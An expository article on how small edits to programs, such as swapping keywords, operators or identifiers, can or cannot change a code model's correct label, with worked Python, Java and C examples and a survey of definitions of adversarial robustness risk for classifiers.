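# Label-changing edits in programs and other discrete inputs

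## What a label is and what counts as a small change to a program

A label is the correct answer for an input, and a label-changing edit is a change to the input that changes that answer. Such edits matter most in work on computer code, where a single symbol can determine what a whole program does. Researchers train neural networks to answer questions about programs, such as whether a function has a security flaw, what it is for, or what it will return. To test how reliable a network is, they alter the code slightly and check whether its answer changes. This test is fair only if the correct answer stays the same. If the edit makes a safe function unsafe, the network should change its answer.

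Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, claim that even a slight disturbance to keywords, the fixed vocabulary of a programming language, "could change the functionality of the original code snippet, resulting in label flipping". When they trained networks on disturbed code, they therefore changed only the names that programmers make up. The claim is surely right for many edits, but they give little evidence for it. They cite a 2018 paper by Sato and colleagues about ordinary text, and their own experiments measure how well networks predict, without running any altered programs. The claim is also unclear, because "label", "flipping" and "small" can each mean more than one thing.

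### What a network receives

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, use a tiny Java function of roughly this kind, which takes two whole numbers and answers whether they are the same:

```java
boolean isEqual(int x, int y) {
    if (x == y) { return true; }
    else { return false; }
}
```

A network receives this text as a sequence of tokens, the smallest units a tokenizer splits it into, such as `if`, `(`, `x` and `==`. The words `boolean`, `int`, `if`, `else` and `return` are keywords, whose meaning the language fixes. The double equals sign is an operator, and the brackets and semicolons are delimiters, which mark where parts begin and end. Keywords, operators and delimiters are the syntax-bearing tokens, because they determine how the computer parses the program or which rule of the language applies. `isEqual`, `x` and `y` are identifiers,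 names the programmer chose. `true` and `false` are literals, values written directly in the code. Li and colleagues speak of protecting keywords, but their method perturbs only identifiers, so it protects operators, delimiters and literals too.

Identifiers have far more harmless substitutes than syntax-bearing tokens do. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses a small C-like language with fourteen operators and fewer than a dozen keywords, but any letter followed by letters and digits can serve as an identifier. A programmer can rename every `x` to any unused name without changing what the program does. Replacing `==` with any of the language's five other comparison operators changes the meaning of the comparison.

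A network computes with numbers, so its first layer uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers often several hundred long, called the token's embedding. Training adjusts these vectors, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar ones. Later layers turn the sequence of vectors into an output. If the output is a choice from a fixed list of answers, the network is a classifier and those answers are its labels.

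### The correct label depends on the question

The correct label is the true answer for an input on a given task, while the classifier's output is its prediction. Suppose `==` in the function above becomes `!=`, so the function now returns true when the numbers differ. If the task is to give the function's output for the inputs 3 and 3, the correct label changes from true to false. If the task is to suggest a name, `isEqual` is now wrong and something like `isDifferent` is right. If the task is to say what the code is for, whether the correct label changes depends on how specific the labels are. "Tests whether two numbers are equal" no longer fits, but "compares two numbers" still does.

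Deciding whether the function is defective is harder. The altered version correctly tests for inequality, and is defective only if the rest of the program needs a different test. In a login routine that compares a typed code with a stored one, it would reject the correct code and accept any other. People have to assign such labels by judgement. For the defect-detection data that Li and colleagues used, four professional security researchers labelled functions from four large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, in two rounds with cross-checking. Someone with the same expertise would have to re-examine an altered function, because running it would not give its label on this task.

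An edit can also change what a program does without changing the label. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained networks to predict the type of an expression, such as number, text or truth value. Replacing 2 with 7, or `true` with `false`, may change everything the program computes, but the type of the expression stays the same. They therefore distinguish label-preserving edits, which keep the correct answer for the task, from behaviour-preserving ones, and they consider requiring unchanged behaviour stricter than many tasks need. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) show a network that names a function correctly but gets the name wrong once print statements for logging are added to the code. Strictly speaking, the added statements change the program's behaviour, but the original name still fits equally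 well.

The rules of the language matter too. Marinov and colleagues asked models whether a program would run or stop with an error, and supplied the formal rules that decide it. In one condition the rules exchanged the meanings of operators, so that `+` subtracted. Under those rules `5 + 3` is 2, though nobody has edited a character. (The models did especially badly here, apparently because they fell back on the usual meanings.)

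### Whose label flips

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made an image classifier err by changing pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They made these altered pictures, which they called adversarial examples, by searching for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. One network labeled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", at an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Random noise did much less harm. A classifier still labeled handwritten digits correctly about half the time when they had so much noise that people could hardly read them.

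Programs also have adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) took a Java function that sorts an array. A network that proposes names for functions predicted the name `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, the network predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. The function still sorts the array, so its correct label is still `sort`.

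A small change can also alter the correct label without altering the prediction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers that were too insensitive to such changes still predicted 3. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction on an input $x$ and $O(x)$ the correct label, and suppose the classifier gets the original right, so that $f(x) = O(x)$. The altered input $x'$ has $O(x') = O(x)$ but $f(x') \neq f(x)$ in the sorting example, and $f(x') = f(x)$ but $O(x') \neq O(x)$ in the digit example.

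Li and colleagues must mean a change in $O$, because a change in $f$ is what their kind of training sets out to find. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples as training material: the trainer searches the permitted alterations of each input for the one that hurts the network most, then adjusts the network to get that one right. Bielik and Vechev write the goal for code roughly as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \subseteq \Delta(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

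Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\Delta(x)$ for the permitted changes to $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this method to cut a network's error on one kind of adversarial example from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the method uses the same label $y$ for the original and the altered input. If the alteration has changed the correct label, the procedure trains the network to give a wrong answer, and does so on the inputs where the network was most likely to give the right one. A trainer could supply a new label for each such edit, but Bielik and Vechev point out that this means executing or analysing every altered program, which takes a lot of computation.

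### Pixels and symbols

Adversarial training on images can keep $y$ because, as Szegedy and colleagues assume, a change too small to see does not normally alter what a picture shows. This assumption is reasonable because the correct label of a photograph is whatever people recognise in it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the example of a panda, and a picture that looks exactly like the original to every viewer still shows a panda. The digit that Tramèr and colleagues altered fits this too, because people could see that it had become a 5.

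This reason doesn't apply to code. A computer executes each symbol as written, so a change that a reader might miss can reverse the result. Symbols also can't change by tiny amounts. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but Java has nothing between `==` and `!=`, so the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol. Yefet and colleagues make this point about programs, and Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) make it about sentences in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. They add that replacing a word or even a character is easy to notice and may change the meaning drastically, in which case people no longer give the original answer either.

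### Three measures of "small"

The obvious way to measure an edit is to count the tokens it touches. One can also measure how far the embeddings move, or how much the program's behaviour changes. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, do the last of these by running two programs $a$ and $b$ on the same inputs $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and taking the share on which they disagree:

$$d_{\text{beh}}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\,[\,a(s_t) \neq b(s_t)\,]$$

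The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. We can calculate this exactly for `isEqual`. A Java `int` has $2^{32}$ possible values, so there are $2^{64}$ possible pairs.

| Edit to `isEqual` | Tokens changed | Share of all pairs with a new output | Output for 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` becomes `z` throughout | 2 | none | same |
| `==` becomes `!=`, and `true` and `false` trade places | 3 | none | same |
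| `true` becomes `false` | 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | different |
| `==` becomes `<=` | 1 | just under half | same |
| `==` becomes `!=` | 1 | all | different |

The edit that touches the most tokens leaves the function's behaviour unchanged, while the one-token edits range from changing almost no outputs to reversing all of them. Turning `true` into `false` gives a function that always returns false. Random testing would practically never catch this, but any program that needs to detect equal numbers would break, so the share of outputs that change depends heavily on which inputs one counts. An edit can also change many outputs without changing a particular label. Switching to `<=` alters nearly half of all outputs but not the one for 3 and 3.

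Siper and colleagues also found a loose link between the size of an edit and the change in behaviour in longer programs, which make trading decisions from past market prices. When they edited the code directly, the two had a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean that larger edits always changed behaviour more. They also trained a model to make edits with a small, medium or large effect on request. Parameter changes made up 86.4% of its edits when they requested a small effect and 0.46% when they requested a large one. Swaps of one comparison operator for another made up about a fifth of the large-effect edits.

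Embedding distance agrees with neither of the other measures. *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding* (2020) plots the hundred most frequent tokens, and `+`, `-`, `*`, `/`, `>=` and `<=` fall in one cluster. Their vectors are close because the operators appear in similar contexts, even though addition and subtraction are opposites. (A two-dimensional plot of many-dimensional vectors shows which vectors are close together better than it shows how close they are.) *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), which studies small changes to prompts for coding models, ranks replacing a token with one of its ten nearest neighbours as a greater disturbance to the meaning than a typo of one or three letters.

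Networks can also produce one embedding for a whole function. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which have a different defect label, and reports cosine similarities of typically 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated functions score under the same networks, but they do show that a short distance does not guarantee an unchanged label. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) finds that rewrites which pass the same tests still move the embeddings of all 14 models it examines. Changes to control flow move them least, while splitting a program up differently or adding inert code moves them more. Embeddings do carry some information about behaviour, since Ahmed and colleagues found equivalent programs closer together than non-equivalent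 ones that had more tokens in common.

The perturbations that Li and colleagues had in mind are small in embedding distance, because they add only a short vector to a token's embedding. A slightly shifted `==` is in general not the embedding of any token, so there is no program to run and no behaviour to compare. Yefet and colleagues describe turning embeddings back into code by choosing the nearest token in the table. With that method, any shift of less than half the distance from `==` to the closest other token gives `==` again, so the program doesn't change. Checking whether a small perturbation of a keyword changes what a program does therefore requires first specifying how a change in an embedding becomes a change of token.

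## How one keyword changes what a program does

Once an edit has put one token in place of another, the definition of the programming language determines what the new program does. This Python function adds up a list of whole numbers:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x < 0:
            break
        s = s + x
    return s
```

The variable `s` holds the running sum, and the loop takes the entries one at a time as `x`. The keyword `break` ends the loop immediately. On the list [3, -1, 4], the function adds 3, reaches -1, leaves the loop and returns 3. With `continue` in place of `break`, it skips only the rest of the current iteration, so it leaves out -1, adds 4 and returns 7.

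If the specification is "sum the non-negative entries", 7 is the correct result and the edit fixes a defective function. If the specification is "sum the entries before the first negative one", the same edit breaks a correct function. The edit flips the defect-detection label in both cases, but in opposite directions.

The two versions return different sums exactly when a positive entry comes somewhere after a negative one. If no entry is zero, this happens for half of the possible sign patterns in a list of three and for 1,013 of the 1,024 in a list of ten. A tester who tried only [3, 4, -1] would get 7 from both versions.

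Now change `<` to `<=` as well. In the version with `break`, the result for [3, 0, 4] drops from 7 to 3, because the loop stops at the zero. In the version with `continue`, no list of integers gives a different sum, because the edit makes the function skip only zeros, and adding a zero has no effect. (A list of floating-point numbers can reveal the edit. On `[0.0]` the function returned `0.0` before and returns the integer `0` after.)

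| Version | [3, -1, 4] | [3, 0, 4] | [3, 4, -1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x < 0` with `break` | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| `x <= 0` with `break` | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| `x < 0` with `continue` | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| `x <= 0` with `continue` | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Whether the operator matters therefore depends on the keyword in the next line. Nobody could classify token swaps as safe or unsafe from the tokens alone, because the same swap is safe in one function and unsafe in another.

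### From text to result

A computer processes a program's text in stages, and an edit can take effect at any stage. First the software splits the text into tokens. It recognises a keyword only by its exact spelling, so a single wrong letter turns `break` into an ordinary identifier. The set of keywords also depends on the version of the language. *Keywords*, in the Python 2 documentation, lists `print` and `exec`, which are function names in Python 3.

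Next a parser groups the tokens according to the grammar. In Python, `if` and `while` both take a condition and a block of statements, so swapping one for the other usually leaves text that still parses. `for` takes a name, the word `in` and something to loop over, so `for x < 0:` is a syntax error. Changing one keyword can also make another illegal. According to the Python documentation, `break` and `continue` may appear only inside a loop, and the body of a function defined within the loop doesn't count as inside it. Changing `while` to `if` in a program with no other loops therefore makes any `break` in that block an error.

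Many languages then check names and types before running the program. These stages differ between languages, so the same edit can have different results. For example, the function `isEqual` tests whether `x == y`. Replacing `==` with `=` makes it assign a value instead of comparing two. Python's parser rejects `if x = y:`. Java's parser accepts the equivalent line, but its type checker rejects it because the assignment produces a whole number where `if` needs a truth value. C accepts the line and runs it. The function copies `y` into `x` and returns true whenever `y` is not zero, so it treats 3 and 5 as equal.

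An edit can lead to five outcomes, and single-token edits to the `continue` version of `total` produce all of them:

| Edit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `if` becomes `for` | Python rejects the program before running it |
| `continue` becomes `brake` | The program stops with an error at the first negative entry |
| `if` becomes `while` | The program never stops once it meets a negative entry |
| `continue` becomes `break` | The program returns a different result, such as 3 instead of 7 |
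| `<` becomes `<=` | No list of integers gives a different result |

The program with `while` never stops because `while x < 0: continue` tests the same `x` over and over. In the `break` version of `total`, the same change from `if` to `while` gives a program that does stop. `break` ends only the nearest enclosing loop, which is now the new `while`, so the function goes on to add the negative entry and returns 6 for [3, -1, 4]. Researchers can find out how often each outcome occurs in real code only by making many such edits and running the programs.

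The misspelling `brake` shows how much the timing of checks matters. According to WG14's *Defect Report #163*, a response from the committee that maintains the C standard, a compiler must issue a diagnostic message if a program uses a name without a visible declaration. In practice C compilers refuse to go further. (The wording behind this rule was untidy. As Múgica noted in *Identifier* (2021), a footnote called an undeclared identifier "a violation of the syntax", and a later proposal, Ballman and Múgica's *Identifier* (2022), would make the declaration an explicit requirement.)

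Python has no declarations to check. When a function uses a name it doesn't define, Python searches for that name while the program runs and raises a `NameError` if it can't find it, according to the Python documentation's *Execution model*. The misspelled function therefore returns 7 for [3, 4] but fails on [3, -1, 4]. It passes every test if none of the test lists contains a negative number.

The result is worse if the program already has a variable called `brake`, as software for a car might, because both C and Python then accept the line. They look up the value, do nothing with it and move on to the addition, so the function adds the negative entries too, without reporting an error.

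### Rules that name the keyword

A formal definition of a language shows why keywords and identifiers behave so differently. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a small C-like language with 78 rules, each describing one step of a computation. A step starts from the statements still to run, a store $\sigma$ that gives the current value of each variable, and a stack $\chi$ that lists the loops in progress, innermost on top.

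When a loop begins a round, the statements of its body go to the front of the list, followed by a marker, LE, for the loop's end. Both `break` and `continue` first discard statements until they reach that marker. Then these two rules apply, where $::$ means "followed by" and $SL$ stands for whatever comes after the loop:

$$\langle \texttt{break} :: \text{LE} :: SL,\; \sigma,\; \chi \rangle \;\Rightarrow\; \langle SL,\; \sigma,\; \mathrm{pop}(\chi) \rangle$$

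$$\langle \texttt{continue} :: \text{LE} :: SL,\; \sigma,\; \chi \rangle \;\Rightarrow\; \langle \mathrm{top}(\chi) :: SL,\; \sigma,\; \mathrm{pop}(\chi) \rangle$$

Both rules remove the innermost loop from the stack, which is what $\mathrm{pop}(\chi)$ means, and leave the variables alone. The `continue` rule also puts that loop, $\mathrm{top}(\chi)$, back at the front of the work to do. That one extra term separates 3 from 7 in the example. When `total` meets -1, the sum is 3 in both versions, and both throw away the pending addition. After `break` only `return s` remains. After `continue` the loop comes first, with the entry 4 still to process. (The small language has `while` loops and no lists, but Python's `for` loop responds to the two keywords in the same way.)

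Operators work similarly. The rule for `<` gives "true" if the left value is smaller than the right one, and the rule for `<=` also gives "true" if the two are equal. Changing one to the other can affect a run only if the run compares two equal values there and later steps use the result.

The rules also show where a keyword edit is harmless. If a round of the loop reaches the marker without executing either keyword, another rule restarts the loop, with the same result as the `continue` rule. So a `continue` as the last statement of a loop body does nothing, but a `break` there ends the loop after one round. In C, swapping the two can also be harmless inside a `switch`, a statement that chooses between cases. As Celeste explains in *Named loops, v3* (2024), C's `break` acts on the nearest enclosing loop or `switch`. A `break` in a `switch` therefore leaves only the `switch`, while `continue`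 starts the next round of the surrounding loop. If the `switch` is the last thing in the loop, the two have the same effect.

An outcome that depends on one language's rules may not hold in another. Thimmaiah and colleagues use a rule that makes a `break` outside any loop a runtime error, so a misplaced `break` causes no error if the program never reaches it. Python would reject the whole file even if the `break` were never reached.

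### Names need only be consistent

The rule for looking up a variable contains no particular name:

$$\frac{\sigma(x) = v}{\langle x,\; \sigma,\; \chi \rangle \to v}$$

The condition is above the line and the step is below it. If the store holds the value $v$ for $x$, then $x$ evaluates to $v$. Here $x$ can be any identifier, whereas `break` in the earlier rule is that literal keyword.

This is why consistent renaming is safe. Suppose a programmer changes `x` to an unused name `z` throughout a program. Every rule that applied to a step of the old program applies to the same step of the new one, with `z` in the store where `x` was. Both runs go through the same values in the same order and end with the same result. Thimmaiah and colleagues relied on this when they prepared 162 programs adapted from human solutions to coding problems. They replaced meaningful variable names with random strings,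 then ran the programs to check that they still produced the expected outputs.

Identifiers must be renamed consistently, though, because changing one in a single place can do as much harm as changing a keyword. Replacing the `x` in `s = s + x` with `s` gives `s = s + s`, and the function returns 0 for every list. In languages such as Java, which let a programmer label a loop and write `break outer`, replacing `outer` in that statement with another loop's label changes where the program goes next.

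Consistently renaming keywords would also leave a program's behavior unchanged if one could edit the language along with the program. In one of their conditions, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, in both the programs and the rules, and the programs ran exactly as before. The spelling of `while` is as arbitrary as the spelling of `x`. But a program contains every occurrence of a local variable, so an editor can rename them all, whereas the meaning of `while` is in the language definition, which ordinary edits to a program can't change.

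### Where renaming goes wrong

The argument for renaming assumed an unused name and a program that is all in view. Each assumption can fail.

If a programmer renames `x` to `s` throughout the `continue` version of `total`, the entry and the running sum become one variable. Each entry now overwrites the sum, and the function returns 8 for [3, -1, 4]. Programmers call this name capture. It can also involve names defined outside the function. Suppose `total` also calls Python's built-in function `len` to get the list's length, and a tool renames `s` to `len`. According to the Python documentation, a name that is given a value anywhere in a function is normally local throughout that function. The call to `len` would therefore fail, because the local `len` would hold a number or have no value yet.

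Programs can also contain names inside strings. Python's `eval` runs a string as code, so a function might compute `eval("s + x")`. A renaming tool that treats strings as plain data will rename `x` everywhere except in this string, and the lookup of `x` will then fail. A program that inspects or looks up its own names while running is using reflection, and those names are part of its data.

Renaming something can also change what a program does if other code depends on the name. In Python, `from module import *` imports a module's public names. Unless the module lists these explicitly, the Python documentation counts every name without a leading underscore as public, so renaming `total` to `_total` removes it from the import. Renaming the parameter `xs` breaks any caller that writes `total(xs=[3, 4])`. Python also finds the function behind an operator by its name. Thimmaiah and colleagues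 give an example in which a class defines `__add__` to subtract, so adding objects holding 10 and 3 gives 7. Renaming that function to `plus` would stop `+` from working for those objects.

How much this matters for research depends on which names a study changes. Yefet and colleagues renamed local variables, where the main danger is capture, which can be prevented by checking that the new name is unused. Bielik and Vechev also list renaming object fields, from `obj.x` to `obj.y`, among their behaviour-preserving edits. Renaming a field preserves behaviour only if no code outside the file uses the field and no code looks it up by a string. Such lookups are common in JavaScript, one of the languages they studied. However, their labels were types, and the field's type would usually stay the same even if the renaming broke another file.

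### Exchanging keywords safely

A keyword can change without harm if enough of the surrounding code changes with it. Thimmaiah and colleagues had to do this because their small language lacks `for`. One of their programs sums the even numbers from `l` to `r`, and the C++ original used a loop of this form:

```c
for (int i = l; i <= r; i++) {
    if (i % 2 == 0) { sum += i; }
}
```

Their version sets `i` to `l` before the loop, replaces the `for` header with `while (i <= r)`, and adds `i = i + 1` at the end of the body. Both versions give 18 for the numbers 3 to 8. Replacing only the word `for` would have caused a syntax error, so a safe edit here has to change the whole loop.

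Even this standard rewrite has a condition. Suppose the loop body starts by skipping odd numbers with `continue`. In the `for` loop, `continue` still runs `i++`, so the next iteration tests a new number. In the `while` loop, it skips `i = i + 1`, so the program tests the same odd number forever. A correct rewrite must also add one to `i` before each such `continue`. Larger catalogues of safe rewrites have many conditions like this, and a tool has to check them.

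### How ordinary language differs

Instructions in English allow more variation in wording and spelling than code does. "Add up the entries" and "sum the entries" ask for the same thing. A reader who sees "stop at teh first negative number" will correct the spelling, often without noticing, because the other words leave only one sensible reading. A compiler may suggest the intended word in its error message, but it does not make the correction and run the program.

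Attacks on language models can change a text's wording while keeping its meaning. Yefet and colleagues describe two common methods, replacing words with synonyms and inserting typing errors, and argue that neither transfers directly to code. A variable's name has to match everywhere it occurs, and the altered program still has to compile. Keywords and operators also rarely have synonyms. C++ is unusual in accepting `and` as another spelling of `&&`.

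English also has words that act like operators. Removing "not" from "add up the entries that are not negative" reverses which entries are added. "Unless", "until", "only" and "all" work similarly, and changing "stop at negative entries" to "skip negative entries" is like changing `break` to `continue`. Code differs from English in degree. In an ordinary sentence, many words can be replaced by a near equivalent and a few determine the logic, so a careless substitution is likely to change the answer only when it hits one of those few. In a program, nearly every keyword and operator determines the logic, and there is no reader to correct a mistake.

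### Why no tool can check every edit

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every keyword edit, whether the edit changes the program's behaviour, so a researcher cannot rely on a tool to discard exactly the edits that do. The general reason is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. Computing the same results as a given original program is such a property.

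The theorem covers arbitrary programs, and one might expect a single changed keyword to be easier to judge. A short program shows that it isn't:

```python
while True:
    q()
    break
```

Let `q` be any function that takes no input, has no side effects, and either finishes or runs forever. If `q` runs forever, the program never reaches its last line, so changing `break` to `continue` makes no difference. If `q` finishes, the original program stops, while the edited one keeps calling `q` forever. A tool that could always tell whether this edit changes what the program does could therefore always tell whether `q` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

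This result rules out a complete method but still allows proofs about particular edits. The proof that `<=` is harmless in the `continue` version of `total` took one sentence. `isEqual` has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all. A practical tool can also return "unknown" when it fails to find a proof. Bielik and Vechev similarly say that predicting properties of programs is usually undecidable, which is why conventional analysis tools use approximations. Running the two versions on the same list proves that an edit changed the behaviour if the sums differ, but equal sums on any number of lists don't prove that the behaviour is unchanged.

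Researchers who need thousands of altered programs therefore tend to choose edits that can't change what a program does. For this reason, Yefet and colleagues only renamed variables and added unused code. They didn't reorder independent statements, because a tool would first have to analyse the program to confirm that the statements were independent. Li and colleagues' decision to leave keywords alone makes sense for the same reason. It excludes some harmless edits, such as changing `<` to `<=` in certain functions, but each of those would need its own proof.

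### Behaviour and label can part ways

Even a perfect test of behaviour would not settle whether the correct label has changed. An edit can leave behaviour alone and still change the label. This function reports whether a list contains a negative number:

```python
def has_negative(xs):
    found = False
    for x in xs:
        if x < 0:
            found = True
            break
    return found
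```

The function gives the same answer for every list if `continue` replaces `break`, but it no longer stops at the first negative entry. On [-1, 3, 4], it reads three entries instead of one. If the task is to predict how many entries the function reads, or how long it takes, this edit changes the correct label. A rule that allows every edit that preserves the function's answers would be too loose for that task.

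| | Correct label kept | Correct label changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour kept** | In `total` with `continue`, `x < 0` becomes `x <= 0`. Task: give the result for [3, 0, 4]. The label stays 7. | In `has_negative`, `break` becomes `continue`. Task: say how many entries the function reads on [-1, 3, 4]. The label changes from 1 to 3. |
| **Behaviour changed** | In `total`, `break` becomes `continue`. Task: give the type of the result. The label stays "integer". | In `total`, `break` becomes `continue`. Task: say whether the function correctly sums the non-negative entries. The label changes from "defective" to "correct". |

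## Definitions of robustness when the correct label can change nearby

Any robustness score has to settle which answer counts as correct once someone has edited the input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two ways of settling it. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits. A classifier $h$ predicts $h(x)$ for a string $x$, and the true labelling $c$ gives the correct label $c(x)$. The ball $B_\rho(x)$ contains $x$ and every string that differs from it in at most $\rho$ bits. For an $x$ drawn at random from the distribution $D$ of inputs, the two risks are

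$$R^C_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x) : h(z) \neq c(x)\big]$$

$$R^E_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x) : h(z) \neq c(z)\big]$$

Constant-in-the-ball risk, $R^C$, compares the prediction on an edited string $z$ with the correct label of the original string. Exact-in-the-ball risk, $R^E$, compares it with the correct label of $z$ itself.

For code, the ball would contain every version of a program within some number of token edits. Suppose the task is to give the output of `isEqual` for 3 and 3. The version with `!=` is one edit away and returns false. A classifier that answers "false" for this version is wrong under the constant-in-the-ball definition but correct under the exact-in-the-ball definition. Adversarial training follows the constant-in-the-ball definition because it keeps the original label $y$ for every altered copy.

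### A perfect classifier with the worst possible score

The parity of a bit string is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd, and changing any one bit makes it even. Changing one bit flips the parity of any string, so a classifier that always gives the right parity must change its answer after every one-bit edit. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible value, but an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0.

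If all strings are equally likely, a classifier that always answers "even" is correct on half of the strings. No edit to those strings can make its answer differ from the original label, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because flipping the first bit pairs each string with one of opposite parity, and each lies in the other's ball. To succeed on either string, a classifier must give both strings that string's label, so it fails on at least one of them.

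Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, list a third definition, prediction-change risk, which asks only whether $h(z)$ differs from $h(x)$ and ignores the correct label altogether. For parity with one edit allowed, the definitions give these values:

| Classifier | Prediction-change risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
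| Always right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "even" | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Parity is an extreme case, but ordinary rules produce the same ranking. Suppose a string is acceptable only if its first three bits are all 1. Of the eight equally likely settings of those bits, 111 is one edit from being unacceptable, and 110, 101 and 011 are each one edit from being acceptable. So a perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 4/8, while one that rejects everything has a risk of only 1/8. Gourdeau (2023) proves in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that rejecting everything has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the perfect classifier for every rule of the form "these bits must all be 1".

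The difference is clearer with a larger ball. Once $\rho$ reaches $n$, every ball contains every string. Any classifier that changes its answer then has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, so the lowest-risk classifier always gives the more common label. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, any classifier that makes even one mistake has a risk of 1, so only the true function has a risk of 0.

A classifier can also make errors close to an input even when its prediction there is hard to change. Suppose the true label is 1 when two particular bits are both 1, but a classifier predicts 1 only when those two and eighteen others are all 1. By the formula of Diochnos and colleagues, changing this classifier's prediction on a random string takes ten flips on average. Reaching a string that it gets wrong takes about one, because setting the two bits to 1 makes the true label 1 and nearly always leaves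 the prediction at 0.

### What someone has to know to compute each risk

The constant-in-the-ball definition became popular partly because it is easy to apply. A tester needs correct labels only for the original inputs and can then query the classifier on as many edited copies as time allows. The exact-in-the-ball definition also requires the correct label of every edited copy, which for code means running or re-examining each one.

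The constant-in-the-ball definition is reasonable if inputs with different labels lie far apart. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a classifier can reach a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 only if the balls around inputs with one label never overlap the balls around inputs with another. Gourdeau's thesis contrasts photographs of boats and dogs, which are well separated, with handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. Code resembles the digits whenever a dataset contains both a faulty function and a repaired version that differs by one operator. Each version lies in the other's ball, so no classifier can satisfy the definition on both.

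In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) recommend the constant-in-the-ball definition for problems where a wide margin separates the classes, and the exact-in-the-ball definition for problems where many inputs lie near a boundary between labels.

### What a learner can achieve on bit strings

The exact-in-the-ball definition never penalises a classifier for giving the correct label, but it makes learning hard. In the standard theory, a learner sees random labelled examples and must, with high probability, output a classifier with low risk. It learns efficiently if the number of examples it needs grows no faster than some power of $n$. The 2019 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues proves that, if the examples may come from any distribution, no learner can efficiently achieve low exact-in-the-ball risk even when the adversary may change only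 one bit, except on trivial problems with only one candidate rule or two that disagree on every string.

For example, suppose the correct label is either the first bit or the second bit, and the two bits are equal in every string that ever occurs. The learner cannot find out which bit determines the label, however many examples it sees. Its ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer, because both rules give the same answers on real data. But an adversary who flips one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so whatever the learner outputs, its adversarial risk is at least 1/2 under one of the rules. The same problem arises in code. If every training program that uses `break` also uses `<`, the data can't show which token determines the label, and editing one of them makes the two possible rules disagree.

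By contrast, learning under constant-in-the-ball risk is possible without assumptions about the distribution. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019, as Gourdeau's thesis reports. Their learner can give every edited copy the label of its original, so it needs no information beyond its examples. This helps little with parity, where the best achievable risk is 1/2.

Assumptions about the distribution make exact-in-the-ball learning possible for small numbers of edits. For rules that require certain bits to be 1, the 2019 paper shows that efficient learning is possible up to a fixed multiple of $\log n$ edits if strings that differ in one bit have similar probabilities. If the number of edits grows faster than $\log n$, efficient learning is impossible even when all strings are equally likely. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau,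 Kanade and colleagues, 2022) extends the positive result to decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules that each test a few bits. It also shows that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the number of edits allowed.

To see where the exponential comes from, suppose an adversary can make ten edits, and consider two rules that each give "yes" only when twenty particular bits are all 1, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each rule with probability of about one in a million, so a sample of a few thousand strings will almost certainly contain only "no" labels under either rule. Yet in more than half of all strings, at least ten of the second rule's bits are already 1. The adversary can set the rest to 1, which makes the second rule give "yes" while the first almost always still gives "no". A learner whose sample contains only "no" labels can't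 determine which rule is correct.

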